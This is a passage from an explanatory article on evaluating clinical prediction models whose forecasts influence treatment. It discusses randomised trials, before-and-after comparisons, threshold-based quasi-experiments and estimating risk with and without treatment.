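Hospitals usually have only the first two rows of the table above, and they need the third. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, the best way to get it is a *cluster randomised trial*, in which randomly chosen caregivers can see the model's forecasts and the others can't. The difference in their patients' average outcomes shows whether using the model helped. The trial would show 150 fewer events per 1,000 patients at Hospital A and 150 more at Hospital B, without anyone having to decide whether the forecast was right.

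Randomising by caregiver makes sense because a doctor who has seen many forecasts may apply what she has learned to patients whose forecasts she can't see. But it takes more patients, since patients of the same doctor tend to have similar results. Even randomising patients one by one, a hospital would need about 120 in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in risk from 30 to 15 per cent, and about 8,000 in each group for a fall from 30 to 28. Some patients would go without a forecast that might have helped them. The result would apply only to the version of the model tested, and van Amsterdam and colleagues leave open how to plan for later updates.

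### Comparing decisions with and without the model

An easier check is to have doctors write down their treatment plan before they see the forecast and again afterwards. If the forecast never changes the plan, it can't have affected patients through treatment decisions. If it does change the plan, the notes don't show whether the new plan was better.

Hospitals can also compare results from before and after they introduced the model. This requires little beyond good records, but it has the same weakness as Harel's comparison of two periods. If a hospital hired more nurses in the same year, or patients' results were already improving, it may wrongly credit the model for the improvement. Guidance from medicines regulators in the United States and Europe includes monitoring after deployment, but van Amsterdam and colleagues find that it focuses on predictive performance, so the monitoring could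 miss a harmful model.

*Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) develops a method that uses the treatment threshold to estimate the effect of treatment. If doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk above 10 per cent, patients at 9.9 and 10.1 per cent are nearly alike, but only those at 10.1 per cent are treated, so a difference in their outcomes is probably due to the treatment. If the hospital later raises the threshold to 15 per cent, it can also compare patients at 12 per cent before and after the change.

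The comparison doesn't require withholding anything at random, but it reveals little about patients far from the threshold. It fails if doctors adjust a patient's data to get him over the threshold. When the hospital updates the model or the threshold using earlier results, one patient's outcome can affect another's treatment, which makes the estimates less reliable. Measuring the treatment's effect near the threshold also doesn't establish that doctors would have chosen worse without a model.

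### Estimating the risk without treatment

The forecast at Hospital A looks wrong only because people compare the risk without the drug to the results of patients who took it. Developers could avoid this by making two conditional predictions for each patient, a 30 per cent risk without the drug and a 15 per cent risk with it. The second would match what Hospital A observes.

An ordinary risk score includes the effects of past decisions, so it can't replace this pair of estimates. Genin and Zezulka, in *Prediction, Projection and Performativity*, consider a case where the people with the highest recorded risk of long-term unemployment are those whom employment offices used to send on the least effective programmes. An office that now denies them better programmes will make the score come true. They worry about predictions in such cases "being correct for the wrong reason".

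Estimating both risks requires either large randomised trials with detailed patient records, or ordinary records that include everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcomes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls the second requirement an assumption of no unobserved confounders, which are hidden factors like the virus strain that only the officials knew. At Hospital A, doctors might withhold the drug only from frail patients, who do badly with or without it. If the records don't include frailty, these patients' results will make the risk without the drug look too high.

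Checking the estimates afterwards is hard too. If every patient takes the drug, no outcome can test the figure of 30 per cent. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026), which deals with repeated treatment decisions, mainly checks its predictions by assuming that its estimates of the treatment's effects are correct. This is partly circular, as the paper acknowledges. The alternative is to drop patients from the analysis once they depart from the treatment plan, and to give more weight to similar patients who keep to it. That works only if enough patients of every kind keep to the plan and the records explain why others didn't, but the paper's data supported neither assumption.

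These methods suit forecasts about individuals, which a hospital can show to some doctors and hide from others. Genin and Zezulka contrast such forecasts with predictions whose diffuse effects on a whole population are harder to anticipate. A newspaper can't easily show a forecast of a bank run to only half of a bank's depositors, because depositors talk to one another. It could withhold forecasts for some banks at random and compare those banks with the others, but it would need many banks, and news of a run at one might frighten depositors at the rest. A single election has no comparison group.
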